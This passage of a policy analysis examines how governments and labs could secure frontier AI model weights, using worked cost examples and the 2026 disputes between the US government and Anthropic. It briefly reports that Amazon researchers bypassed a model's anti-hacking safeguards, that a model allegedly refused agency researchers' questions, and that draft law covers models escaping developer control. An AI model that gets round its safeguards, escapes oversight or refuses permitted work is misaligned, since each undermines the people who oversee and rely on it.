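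The most visible warning of the year was about distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, rather than stolen weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had done this on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests. The labs could have seen those requests on their own servers, so publishing the details probably put fewer secret sources at risk than a warning about a planned theft would. Toner (2026) argued in Senate testimony in April that the response to distillation should favor measures, such as sharing threat intelligence, that also help against other threats.

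### Can labs warn each other?

Labs can share some of this information without the government. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), the director of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, says all six of its members have agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying model abilities. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement leaves out SpaceXAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that three of the members were using the group to detect distillation.

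A lab has little direct reason to warn its rivals. Suppose there are five labs like the imaginary one, and a warning from one lowers the yearly chance of theft at each of the others by one percentage point. Society gains $800 million a year, of which the other four labs receive $80 million. The lab that sent the warning gains nothing and may have to admit that hackers got in. It will share only if it expects useful warnings in return, or if the group lets it report anonymously.

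Antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and a 2015 law exempted such sharing from antitrust claims. But that law expired in September 2025, and Congress took about six weeks to extend it temporarily. Mitch and colleagues also wanted Congress to make clear that the law covers AI labs and weaknesses specific to AI.

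The legal risk is greater if labs agree on what to do about a threat. An agreement to delay new models until every lab reached SL4 might make the labs safer, but it would also reduce competition, and a court could treat it as illegal. An agreement not to hire anyone whom one lab suspected of spying could harm an innocent person's career. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government. His group represents the companies that would benefit, but the request is reasonable, because without such guidance a cautious lawyer will advise a lab to share nothing.

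### When the lab spends less

Government protection can lead a lab to cut its own. Suppose the government's agents arrest, expel or scare off half the people who would otherwise have stolen the imaginary lab's model. The chance of theft is then half as large at every level of lab spending, so with no spending it is 10 percent instead of 20. The lab's yearly cost in millions of dollars becomes

s + 2,000 × 0.10 × e^(−s/100) = s + 200 × e^(−s/100)

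This is lowest when s = 100 × ln 2, or about 69. The lab cuts its spending from $139 million to $69 million, and the chance of theft is 10% ÷ 2, or 5%, the same as before.

With this curve, another $1 million of spending saves the lab $1 million when the risk is 5 percent, so the lab stops spending at that point whatever the initial risk was. Outsiders still expect to lose $900 million a year. The lab gets the whole $69 million benefit, and if the government's program cost more than that, society would be worse off.

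Government help that doubles the effect of each dollar the lab spends works like the shared research in the previous section. The lab cuts its budget, but only to $104 million, and the chance of theft falls to 2.5 percent.

| Government help | Lab's yearly spending | Chance of theft | Expected external loss | Total yearly cost to society, before the cost of the help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $139m | 5% | $900m | $1,139m |
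| Halves the chance of theft at every level of spending | $69m | 5% | $900m | $1,069m |
| Makes each dollar twice as effective | $104m | 2.5% | $450m | $604m |

Arrests, sanctions and operations against foreign hackers are closest to the second row, because they protect a lab whatever it does. Test attacks and specific technical warnings are closer to the third row, because they show a lab where to spend and help only if it acts on them. Background checks have some of both effects, because they make a lab's access limits more effective but can also replace checks it would have paid for itself.

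The size of the offset depends on the formula for the chance of theft. Suppose it were instead 20% ÷ (1 + s/25). Without help, the lab would spend $75 million and again run a 5 percent risk. Government help that halved the chance of theft at every level of spending would lower the lab's spending to $46 million, and help that made each dollar twice as effective would lower it to $58 million. In both cases the risk would fall to about 3.5 percent. A lab would cut its budget under either formula, but the cut would cancel the government's help completely only under the earlier one. Nobody knows which formula better describes a real lab. A rule that set a minimum level of security would limit the cut, which is one reason to combine help with a mandate.

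Two kinds of help avoid the problem. One is a warning, which can raise a lab's spending if the lab had underestimated the danger. Suppose the imaginary lab thinks its chance of theft without any security is 10 percent, when it is really 20 percent. It spends $69 million and unknowingly runs a 10 percent risk. If the government corrects its estimate, the lab spends $139 million and the risk falls to 5 percent, which saves society about $930 million a year. Telling a lab that the danger is smaller than it thought would have the opposite effect.

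Government help against thieves the lab can't stop also doesn't crowd out the lab's own security spending. In the earlier example, a spy agency has a 2 percent chance of stealing the model whatever the lab does, so the lab spends nothing extra to stop it and has nothing to cut. If counterintelligence lowered the chance to 1 percent, society would save $200 million a year. This is the best case for government help, and also where the government's advantage over the lab is greatest.

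### Staff, nationality and dependence on the state

Screening staff for espionage means collecting information about their finances, travel and foreign relatives. A government that keeps monitoring them after they are hired will learn much that is unrelated to espionage. Employees might also be less willing to report safety problems to the public if they feared it could affect their clearance. If the government tells the lab only whether an employee passed or failed, the lab learns less about its staff, but the employee may not know what to contest. Any program would need an appeals process and limits on how long agencies keep the information.

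Foreign researchers would bear most of the suspicion if labs voluntarily had their staff screened. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, aimed to catch people who stole American technology for China. Several cases against academics collapsed, and the department ended the program partly because many people believed it treated those with ties to China more harshly. American employers generally may not reject people because of their national origin, except for jobs that require a security clearance by law. Voluntary screening might not qualify for that exception, so a lab that acted on the results could be sued.

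Nationality is also a poor test of who is a spy. If half of the 2,000 people in the earlier example were foreign and both spies were among them, excluding foreigners would remove 998 innocent people, some of whom would go to work for rivals abroad. Limiting what any one employee can copy works against spies of every nationality.

A lab that depends on the government for protection may find it harder to refuse the government's other requests. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026 after the company refused contract terms that allowed any lawful use of its models, according to Fudan University. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes how the government made the company cut off allied governments' access to a model in June. The June memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against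 its policies. A waiver could preserve threat sharing under such a contract for at most a year. If a lab stops receiving warnings because of an unrelated dispute, its weights become easier to steal, and outsiders bear most of the risk.

### Information, enforcement and distortion

Counterintelligence requires knowing which foreign services are after the weights and how they work, which governments are better placed than labs to find out. An agency can warn a lab without estimating the external loss or knowing how security spending lowers the risk. But it must know enough about the lab's systems and staff to recognize which intelligence is relevant, and labs may be reluctant to share that information.

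Labs can refuse government help or ignore a warning, so there is almost nothing to enforce. Counterintelligence agencies are also hard to hold to account, because they keep most of their work secret and their successes are thefts that never happened. A legislature's intelligence committees could at least ask how quickly warnings reached labs and whether the labs fixed the weaknesses that government testers found.

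When government help protects a lab regardless of the lab's own security efforts, the main distortion is that it crowds out those efforts. The loss of foreign researchers is the main distortion if the help involves vetting. Government help can also favor labs that already have cleared employees or good relations with the administration. A new lab with a dangerous model may need a warning more than Google does but have nobody cleared to receive it.

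## Can chip access and government contracts carry security conditions?

Governments can make good security a condition of things labs want, above all advanced chips and public contracts. Such conditions often need no new law, and labs can refuse them. In the United States, most existing conditions protect exported chips or government data, and few protect the copies of a model that a lab keeps on its own systems. Federal contracts are probably too small a part of most labs' business to persuade them to accept a very strict condition. The threat of losing access to chips could persuade them, but a threat that strong also tempts officials to use it for other purposes. Two disputes between the Trump administration and Anthropic in 2026 show how that can happen.

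### When a lab accepts a condition

A lab will accept a security condition if the benefit is worth more to it than the cost of complying. The imaginary lab's security spending and its own expected loss from theft total $239 million a year at the security level it prefers and $379 million at the level that is best for society. It will therefore agree to the higher level, which requires $369 million of security spending, in return for any benefit worth more than $140 million a year. If strict security also slows its research and costs it $500 million a year in lost business, the benefit has to be worth more than $640 million a year.

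Labs with the widest security gap need the largest reward. Suppose a second lab would lose $10 billion from a theft instead of $2 billion. It already spends $300 million on security, and a benefit worth $19 million a year is enough to raise that to $369 million. A third lab expects to lose only $100 million because it worries only about spies who would use its model secretly. Without a benefit, it would spend nothing on security, and it would need one worth about $350 million to reach the same level. A condition with a fixed reward therefore attracts the labs with the smallest security gap.

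Conditions also don't bind labs that can do without the benefit, whereas a security mandate would. A lab that already has enough chips can ignore the terms on new ones, and a lab with plenty of private customers can give up government contracts.

### What conditions exist

| Condition | Who faces it | What it requires for security | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule of January 2025 | Cloud companies building large data centers in most foreign countries | The government's strictest security baseline for civilian cloud services | The Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 and stopped enforcing it |
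| Chip licenses for the Gulf | Microsoft, the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain | Security and reporting terms that the department has not published in full | The department approved them in the autumn of 2025 |
| Order on federal land of January 2025 | Companies leasing federal sites for frontier data centers | Measures to protect labs and data centers | President Trump revoked it in July 2025 |
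| Customer checks by cloud companies | American cloud companies with foreign customers | Identifying the customer, with no duty to protect weights | The department proposed it in January 2024 and had not made it final two years later |
| Federal cloud authorization (FedRAMP) | Cloud services that federal agencies use | A list of controls that an outside firm tests | In force |
| Defense contractor cybersecurity program (CMMC) | Defense suppliers that hold sensitive government information | 110 controls at the middle of three levels | Phasing in from November 2025 to November 2028 |
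| Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 | Companies that supply AI to the Pentagon | A framework covering theft and tampering, among other risks | Law since December 2025, but it binds suppliers only through later contract terms |

### Chips, land and cloud services

An American company needs no license to sell chips inside the United States, so export conditions affect a lab only if it, or the cloud company it rents from, builds abroad. The diffusion rule was the most ambitious attempt to impose such conditions. It would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost everywhere except to a group of close allies, and it put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control for the first time. Cloud companies could have earned general permission to build in most other countries by meeting security standards. Those standards would also have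 protected the weights of any lab that stored them in those data centers.

The Commerce Department withdrew the rule days before companies had to comply. Officials objected to the paperwork and to placing friendly countries in a second tier. They promised a replacement, but the department has since mostly set terms one license or one country at a time.

The Gulf licenses take that approach, letting each of the two companies buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or the equivalent, if it meets what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements. American law keeps most details of export licenses confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the terms protect model weights or only keep chips from reaching China. Weight security matters because OpenAI plans to use a large data center in Abu Dhabi. A license can require guards, logs and background checks there,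 but it can't stop the host government from using its own police and courts to enter the building.

Federal land gives the government simpler leverage because it can write security terms into its leases. President Biden's order would have required security at data centers on federal sites, which would have protected the weights of models trained or run there. President Trump's administration still offers federal sites to data center companies, so it could put similar terms into the leases without a new law. But companies can build on private land instead, so they will accept strict terms only if the federal site has enough advantages, such as existing power lines and faster permits.

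Cloud companies could enforce conditions on labs that own no data centers. The rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would only require these companies to identify foreign customers and report some large training runs. Lennart Heim and other compute governance researchers would go further and have cloud companies act as checkpoints for AI regulation. A cloud company could, for example, refuse to run a very large training job for a lab without a security certificate. It controls the machines and can see how much computing each customer uses, but someone else would have to check the lab's offices, laptops and hiring.

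A cloud company may also be reluctant to turn away a large customer, especially one it partly owns. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Yet in June 2026 Amazon's researchers found a weakness in an Anthropic model, and Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials. This suggests a cloud company will sometimes report a lab it has a large stake in, though one case is little evidence of what it would do if reporting cost it revenue.

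A condition on chips sold in the United States would reach much further, since every American frontier lab continually needs new chips. It would require a new law and would in effect be a security mandate enforced by chip sellers. Very few companies sell such chips, so the sellers would be easy to monitor.

### What federal buyers require now

FedRAMP, the government's program for authorizing cloud services, sorts services by how much harm a breach could do. A service at the highest level must meet about 400 controls, which an accredited outside firm tests. The program protects what agencies put into the cloud and the copy of a model that runs there. But Mitch and colleagues point out that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have reached federal customers through clouds that were already approved, without applying the full set of controls to the systems where they develop their models.

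A thief will target the copy that is easiest to steal. Suppose the imaginary lab has a 5 percent yearly risk of theft on its own systems and puts a second copy in a government cloud with a 0.5 percent risk. The chance that the model is stolen rises to about 5.5 percent. The public is slightly worse off even though the government's copy is very safe, because there is one more copy to steal.

The defense contractor program also covers only systems that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and a lab's main weights don't usually count as that. The program has three levels: suppliers assess themselves at the first, most will need a certificate from an outside firm at the second, and government assessors check for protection against advanced attackers at the third.

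Section 1513 of the defense authorization act could close this gap. It directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, and defines AI to include model weights and the methods used to develop them. It lists theft, tampering and disloyal staff among the risks, allows the Pentagon to build on the contractor program, and calls for stricter protection of the most capable systems, which the best-equipped attackers will want most. Section 1512 covers the Pentagon's own policy for securing the AI it uses. The act called for a progress report to Congress by mid-June 2026. The framework won't bind any lab until the Pentagon writes it into contracts, and a supplier's duties will then depend on how much of its business the contract terms cover.

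### RAND's SecureAI option

Mitch and colleagues sketch a fuller version called SecureAI. The White House budget office would issue a memorandum extending existing software security rules to frontier labs, and a new clause in federal purchasing rules would require authorization for any AI system that agencies buy. An expanded FedRAMP office would run the program. It would not need an act of Congress, so it could start sooner than a mandate.

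The office would first decide how sensitive the government's intended use is. The lab would then write a security plan and hire an accredited firm to test it. An authorization would last about two years, and the lab would have to report incidents, scan for weaknesses and undergo a new assessment after a major change to the model. If monitoring revealed a problem, the lab would write a plan with deadlines for fixing it, and the office would decide whether the plan was adequate. The office could suspend new federal work or revoke the authorization if the lab failed to act.

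| Authorization | Example of government use | Protection required, on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel and financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement, or data on critical infrastructure | SL4 |
| High | Secret and top-secret intelligence, military decisions | SL5 |

The tiers are based on the government's data and decisions, which is sensible for protecting the government but less suited to closing the security gap. If a lab's most dangerous model helped an agency sort job applications, it would need at most SL3, although its theft could do just as much harm as the theft of a model that reads intelligence reports. To use the program to reduce the external loss, the office would have to set the tier by what a thief could do with the model.

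The top tier also has a practical problem. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, so an office that applied the table literally would exclude every lab from secret work. It would probably have to approve labs on a promise to improve, as agencies often do with other suppliers, and the strictness of the requirement would then depend on the deadline for improving.

Mitch and colleagues recognize that if an opt-in program demands too much, labs will stop selling to agencies and the government will lose access to the best models.

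### How much is federal work worth to a lab?

Anthropic, a leading AI lab, gets less than 1 percent of its yearly revenue from contracts with government agencies, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, which draws on the company's filing to sell shares. Its July 2025 contract with the Pentagon was for $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

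Suppose the imaginary lab has $10 billion in annual revenue, earns 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, and gets 1 percent of its revenue from federal agencies. Federal work is then worth $40 million a year to it, less than the $140 million that the strict condition costs. Federal sales would have to reach $350 million, or 3.5 percent of revenue, for the lab to accept the condition. If the condition also cost it $500 million by slowing its research, that threshold would rise to $1.6 billion, or 16 percent.

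A milder condition would work better. For $40 million a year, the lab would agree to spend up to $244 million on security. That would cut its risk of theft from 5 percent to under 2 percent and the total cost to society from $1,139 million to about $594 million. Even a small contract can therefore greatly reduce risk and total cost if the government asks for no more than the contract is worth. This result depends on the invented curve, and it would not hold if protection improved only in large steps.

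The government could also increase the benefit by applying the condition when contractors use the model. If federal agencies brought the lab $40 million of profit and companies working on federal contracts another $150 million, a rule covering both would support the strict condition, but a rule covering only agencies would not.

Labs differ in how much they depend on government contracts. According to Mint, SpaceX, which owns the lab SpaceXAI, said in its share filing that its relationships with government agencies are critical to its business. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell agencies a great deal besides AI. A procurement condition would therefore most affect labs inside companies with large public contracts, whether or not their models would be the most dangerous if stolen or leaked.

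### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In the first dispute of 2026, Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. When talks failed in February, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The designation keeps a company's products out of the military and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. No American company had received the designation before, according to Herrera and Nolan.

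The government defends the exclusion as a security measure. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. A buyer can reasonably want software that works when needed, but none of these reasons concerns the risk of someone stealing the weights.

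Anthropic says the government punished it for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Two courts have reached different results because the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation violated the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law doesn't require bad intent by the supplier. It was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory influence it through updates.

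Seventeen former national security officials have asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, four days after he announced the decision, and that the officials called this sequence a sign of pretext. They also warned that labs will hesitate to build safeguards into their models if one the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

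The case is still open. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

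Even a small government contract can give the government leverage to impose security conditions. Federal agencies provide less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, yet the company warned investors of possible material losses, since other customers may drop a supplier that the government calls a risk. The threat of that label could push a lab to secure its model weights. It did not make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms, but the company treated those terms as a matter of principle and might respond differently to a demand for stronger security.

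### The June export restrictions

Four months later the administration used export controls against the same company. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use for hacking. Amazon researchers found a way around some of the safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. The next day, according to Herrera and Nolan, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department then sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. American export rules count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

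Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The restrictions lasted until June 30, and access returned on July 1.

The two sides describe the same days quite differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaw narrow. The company had seen the technique find a few minor, known software weaknesses, which it said other public models could find without a bypass. It added that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases.

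White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw, and that Amodei refused because he didn't consider it serious, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Sacks also denied any link to the earlier disputes, Tom's Hardware reports. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

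The restrictions had a security rationale, as officials worried about Chinese access to the model. Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos, and the administration suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. News reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

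But the letter did not make the weights more secure. They stayed on the same servers behind the same defenses while the models were offline, so a spy could have copied them as easily on June 13 as on June 11. The shutdown mainly hurt customers, who had to find another model overnight.

The legal footing is also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "very shaky", because Congress never wrote these powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the action a significant new use of export controls and asked what it means for the rest of the industry. Kessler said the department could issue such private letters without the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give license applications. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected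 that officials now make major policy through letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all.

The threat reached other labs too. DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools" to use if they skip the voluntary testing program in the president's June order. After the restrictions ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government, beginning with early access for testing, according to GovConWire. Even if this pressure is effective, it means that a lab's real obligations are set in private negotiations, where outsiders cannot see whether the government asked for better protection of weights, something unrelated, or nothing.

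### What discretion does to a security condition

A lab has a reason to meet a condition only if meeting it changes what happens next. Let *B* be the yearly value of the benefit, *p* the chance that the lab keeps it if it complies, and *q* the chance that it keeps it anyway if it doesn't. The imaginary lab spends $369 million on security if

B × (p − q) > $140 million

Suppose a contract is worth $200 million a year, and a lab that complies with its security conditions always keeps it, while one that doesn't has a 10 percent chance of keeping it undetected. Complying then raises the expected value of the contract by $180 million a year. If the lab expects a 30 percent chance of losing the contract over an unrelated dispute even with perfect security, that gain falls to $120 million. A lab whose security costs are between those two amounts would comply in the first case but not in the second.

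Officials can also weaken the condition by being too lenient. The Pentagon has kept an interest in Anthropic's Mythos model despite the exclusion, according to the former officials' filing. If agencies badly want a lab's model, the lab will doubt that they would refuse it over weak security, so *q* rises.

This problem is worse for a secure building, which takes years to finish and is worth building only if the lab keeps the benefit afterward. If a lab has a 10 percent chance each year of losing a contract for an unrelated reason, it has only a 59 percent chance of still holding that contract after five years.

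Chip access is worth so much that labs would have reason to comply despite a good deal of this uncertainty. If access to new chips were worth $3 billion a year to the lab, compliance would have to raise its chance of keeping that access by only 5 percentage points, or 21 points with the research delay. But a lab that could lose $3 billion would also agree to an SL5 program costing $2 billion a year, which for the model in the example would leave society about $860 million a year worse off than no condition at all. Unlike contracts, chip access puts little limit on how much damage a mistaken official can do.

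Lawmakers can keep security conditions while limiting officials' discretion. They could publish the terms, apply them to every lab, and let an independent assessor decide whether a lab meets them. A lab that fell short could get time to fix the problem before losing any benefit, as in RAND's SecureAI plan, rather than the 90 minutes that Anthropic got. Lawmakers could also bar officials from using the security rule to withdraw the benefit for reasons unrelated to security.

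Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would limit the government's power to halt AI models. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt one, and no other official could suspend it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A halt would require a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that these thresholds are high and that the draft comes from a company it would regulate. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Poorly secured model weights aren't on that list, so a judge might be unable to act until a thief was about to use them. The draft, as reported, also wouldn't stop the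 Pentagon from excluding a supplier.

### Information, enforcement and distortion

To set a condition well, the government needs to know nearly everything it needs for a mandate, plus how much the benefit is worth to each lab. Labs have a strong incentive to claim that they would refuse. When unsure, a regulator that can compel spending should aim high, but an agency offering a contract should aim low, because a lab that refuses goes back to spending $139 million and leaves society with the full $1,139 million. If the government doesn't know whether a contract is worth $40 million or $140 million to the lab, it does better to ask for $244 million of spending than for $369 million.

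The main strength of this approach is enforcement, because the agency already controls what the lab wants and doesn't have to prove harm or collect a fine. Assessors can check a lab before each renewal, using the same audit methods a mandate would need. The government has less leverage once it has granted the benefit, since chips keep working for years after delivery. It can still reserve the right in a license to refuse the next shipment, which matters to a lab that must keep buying chips to stay at the frontier. Contracts come up for renewal more often, but an agency that has built its work around one model will find it expensive to stop using it.

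Discretion is the main distortion, and after the 2026 episodes it is hard to dismiss as a theoretical worry. Strict export terms can also send foreign buyers to Chinese chips, and heavy procurement terms can leave agencies with worse models or shut out small labs that can't afford the certificate. A lab might satisfy the government by guarding one copy of its weights very well without improving security on the rest of its systems. A condition can prevent this only if it covers every copy.

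## Which instruments work together, and which undercut one another?

Most of the federal proposals of 2026 combine instruments. Liability and a security mandate work well together because each covers some of the other's weaknesses. Government help protects the public better if a mandate stops the lab from cutting its own spending in response. Other combinations conflict. A safe harbor can remove a lab's reason to do more than the standard, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage the incident reports that regulators need.

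### Shavell's four considerations

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the standard account of when a government should rely on lawsuits and when on rules. Shavell asks who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Companies usually know more than officials about their own precautions, which favors liability. Shavell makes an exception for risks that take special expertise or research to understand. Theft of model weights is partly such a risk, since a lab knows its own servers best but an intelligence agency knows more about foreign spies.

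The next two considerations favor regulation. First, a judgment-proof lab, one that could not pay the damages it would owe, has too little incentive to take care, though this matters mainly for small labs and for catastrophes. Second, injurers can escape lawsuits when a harm is spread over many people, appears years later, or is hard to trace to anyone. All three can happen after a theft, and nobody can sue over a lost military advantage.

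Liability is usually cheaper to run than inspection, because it costs almost nothing until someone is hurt. Suppose inspecting the imaginary lab costs $20 million a year, while a lawsuit over a theft costs the two sides $500 million in total. At a 2.5 percent annual risk of theft, lawsuits cost at most $12.5 million a year on average, so inspection costs at least $7.5 million a year more. But there are only a handful of labs to inspect, and the extra cost is small compared with what better security can save.

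Shavell concluded that many dangerous activities need both liability and regulation. He also argued that obeying a regulation shouldn't free a company from liability, because a company with unusually high risks would then have no reason to do more than the rule requires. For weight theft, the chance of escaping a lawsuit is probably the most important of his four considerations for choosing between the two, so liability alone would leave much of the security externality in place.

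### When nobody can predict the court

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives another reason to use both liability and regulation. Under negligence law, a company that can't predict how much care a court will require may take too much or too little.

Suppose all the imaginary lab's victims can sue, and recover their full losses if the court finds the lab careless. If the lab thinks the court will require between $319 million and $419 million of security spending, with every figure equally likely, it spends $391 million. This is more than the $369 million that is best for society, because a little extra spending greatly lowers the lab's chance of losing in court. If the lab thinks the court could require anything from nothing to $738 million, it spends only $335 million, because another million barely lowers that chance.

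A regulation can make up the shortfall by setting a minimum. Kolstad and colleagues found that this minimum should be lower than if the government relied on regulation alone.

A variation on the worked example shows one way liability and a security mandate can work together. Suppose a theft from one lab would cost outsiders $3 billion and a theft from another would cost them $48 billion, while each lab would itself lose $2 billion. A regulator that can't tell the labs apart has to set the same minimum security spending for both, and the best minimum is $401 million. If the labs also face strict liability, victims win half their cases, and the labs can pay, the lab with the more dangerous model spends $395 million without a mandate. The regulator can then lower the minimum to $230 million, the best level for the other lab, and the total yearly cost to society falls from $1,001 million to $918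 million.

### Pairs in the worked example

In the table, "weak liability" means strict liability under which victims win one case in four and the lab can pay at most $8 billion.

| Instruments | Lab's yearly spending | Chance of theft | Total yearly cost to society, before the cost of government help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak liability | $208m | 2.5% | $708m |
| Weak liability and a required $250m | $250m | 1.6% | $578m |
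| Weak liability and a rule that every theft must be traceable | $248m | 1.7% | $582m |
| Liability for a lab that can pay in full, and a required $250m | $256m | 1.5% | $564m |
| Help that halves the chance of theft at every level of spending | $69m | 5% | $1,069m |
| The same help and a required $139m | $139m | 2.5% | $639m |
| Weak liability and an 80% matching subsidy | $369m | 0.5% | $469m |
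| Full strict liability and a 90% matching subsidy | $599m | 0.05% | $609m |

A lab subject to both liability and a spending mandate spends the larger of the amounts each would lead it to spend alone, so the two effects don't add together. A required $250 million raises spending when weak liability would lead the lab to spend only $208 million. It has no effect on a lab that can pay every judgment, which would spend $256 million anyway. Even then, the requirement has some value because it limits the damage if courts favor labs more than expected.

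Liability also makes a mandate easier to enforce. Without liability, the lab saves $140 million a year by ignoring a rule that requires $369 million in security spending. Under weak liability, better security lowers the damages the lab expects to pay, so breaking the rule saves only $81 million. If the fine is $365 million, the lab obeys when its chance of paying exceeds 22 percent, compared with 38 percent without liability. A government contract would have to be worth only $81 million a year, rather than $140 million, to persuade the lab to accept the same security requirement.

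A mandate can strengthen liability in return if it requires good records. In the third row's scenario, a lab must keep logs good enough for every victim to trace the harm, though courts still reject half the claims. This doubles the victims' chances of winning and raises spending by $40 million, even though the rule doesn't say how well the lab must guard its weights. The lab wouldn't keep such logs voluntarily, because they help the people suing it.

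Government help and a spending mandate work better together. Help that halves the chance of theft leads the lab to cut its security budget until the risk is back at 5 percent. If a rule holds its spending at $139 million, the risk falls to 2.5 percent. The rule requires only what the lab spent before the help began, so the lab has little reason to object. It should take effect before the help does, because officials who first checked afterward would see spending of $69 million and might think it normal.

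Combining subsidies with liability can lead the lab to overspend on security. Without liability, the right matching rate is 90 percent. A lab that already pays for all the harm needs no subsidy, and keeping the 90 percent match would lead it to spend $599 million. Under weak liability, the right rate is 80 percent, and the government pays $295 million a year instead of the $332 million it would pay without liability. A legislature that passes a liability law therefore needs to lower any subsidy it has already set.

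### Safe harbors for certified labs

Once a lab meets the standard for a safe harbor, liability gives it no reason to spend more, so it will tend to spend only what the standard requires. Under full strict liability, the imaginary lab would spend $369 million, but a safe harbor for labs that spend $250 million would cut that to $250 million.

The result can be better if liability starts out weak. Under present law, the hypothetical lab expects to pay $1.2 billion after a theft and spends about $186 million.

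| Spending that earns the safe harbor | Lab's response | Chance of theft | Total yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | Spends $186m | 3.1% | $811m |
| $150m | Accepts and spends $150m | 4.5% | $1,043m |
| $250m | Accepts and spends $250m | 1.6% | $578m |
| $369m | Declines and spends $186m | 3.1% | $811m |

The lab would accept a safe harbor standard of up to about $254 million. A lenient standard would leave the public worse off than no safe harbor, and an ideal one would have no effect because the lab would reject it. Even with a $250 million standard, victims of the thefts that still happened would collect nothing from the lab.

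*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes such a trade. Government would license several private bodies, and a lab could choose to submit to one of them. The body would check that the lab met a heightened standard of care, and in return the lab couldn't be sued when its customers misused its models. A lab would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

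A thief isn't a customer, so the protection might not apply to stolen models. Ball's own comparison supports this distinction. He finds it incoherent to sue a power company because a customer misused electricity, but accepts that the company can owe damages if its badly maintained lines start a fire. A lab that loses its weights through poor security is more like the company with bad lines. If a legislature limited the protection to misuse by customers, certified labs would keep their reason to protect the weights. If the protection covered misuse by anyone, including thieves, it would create the problem shown in the table.

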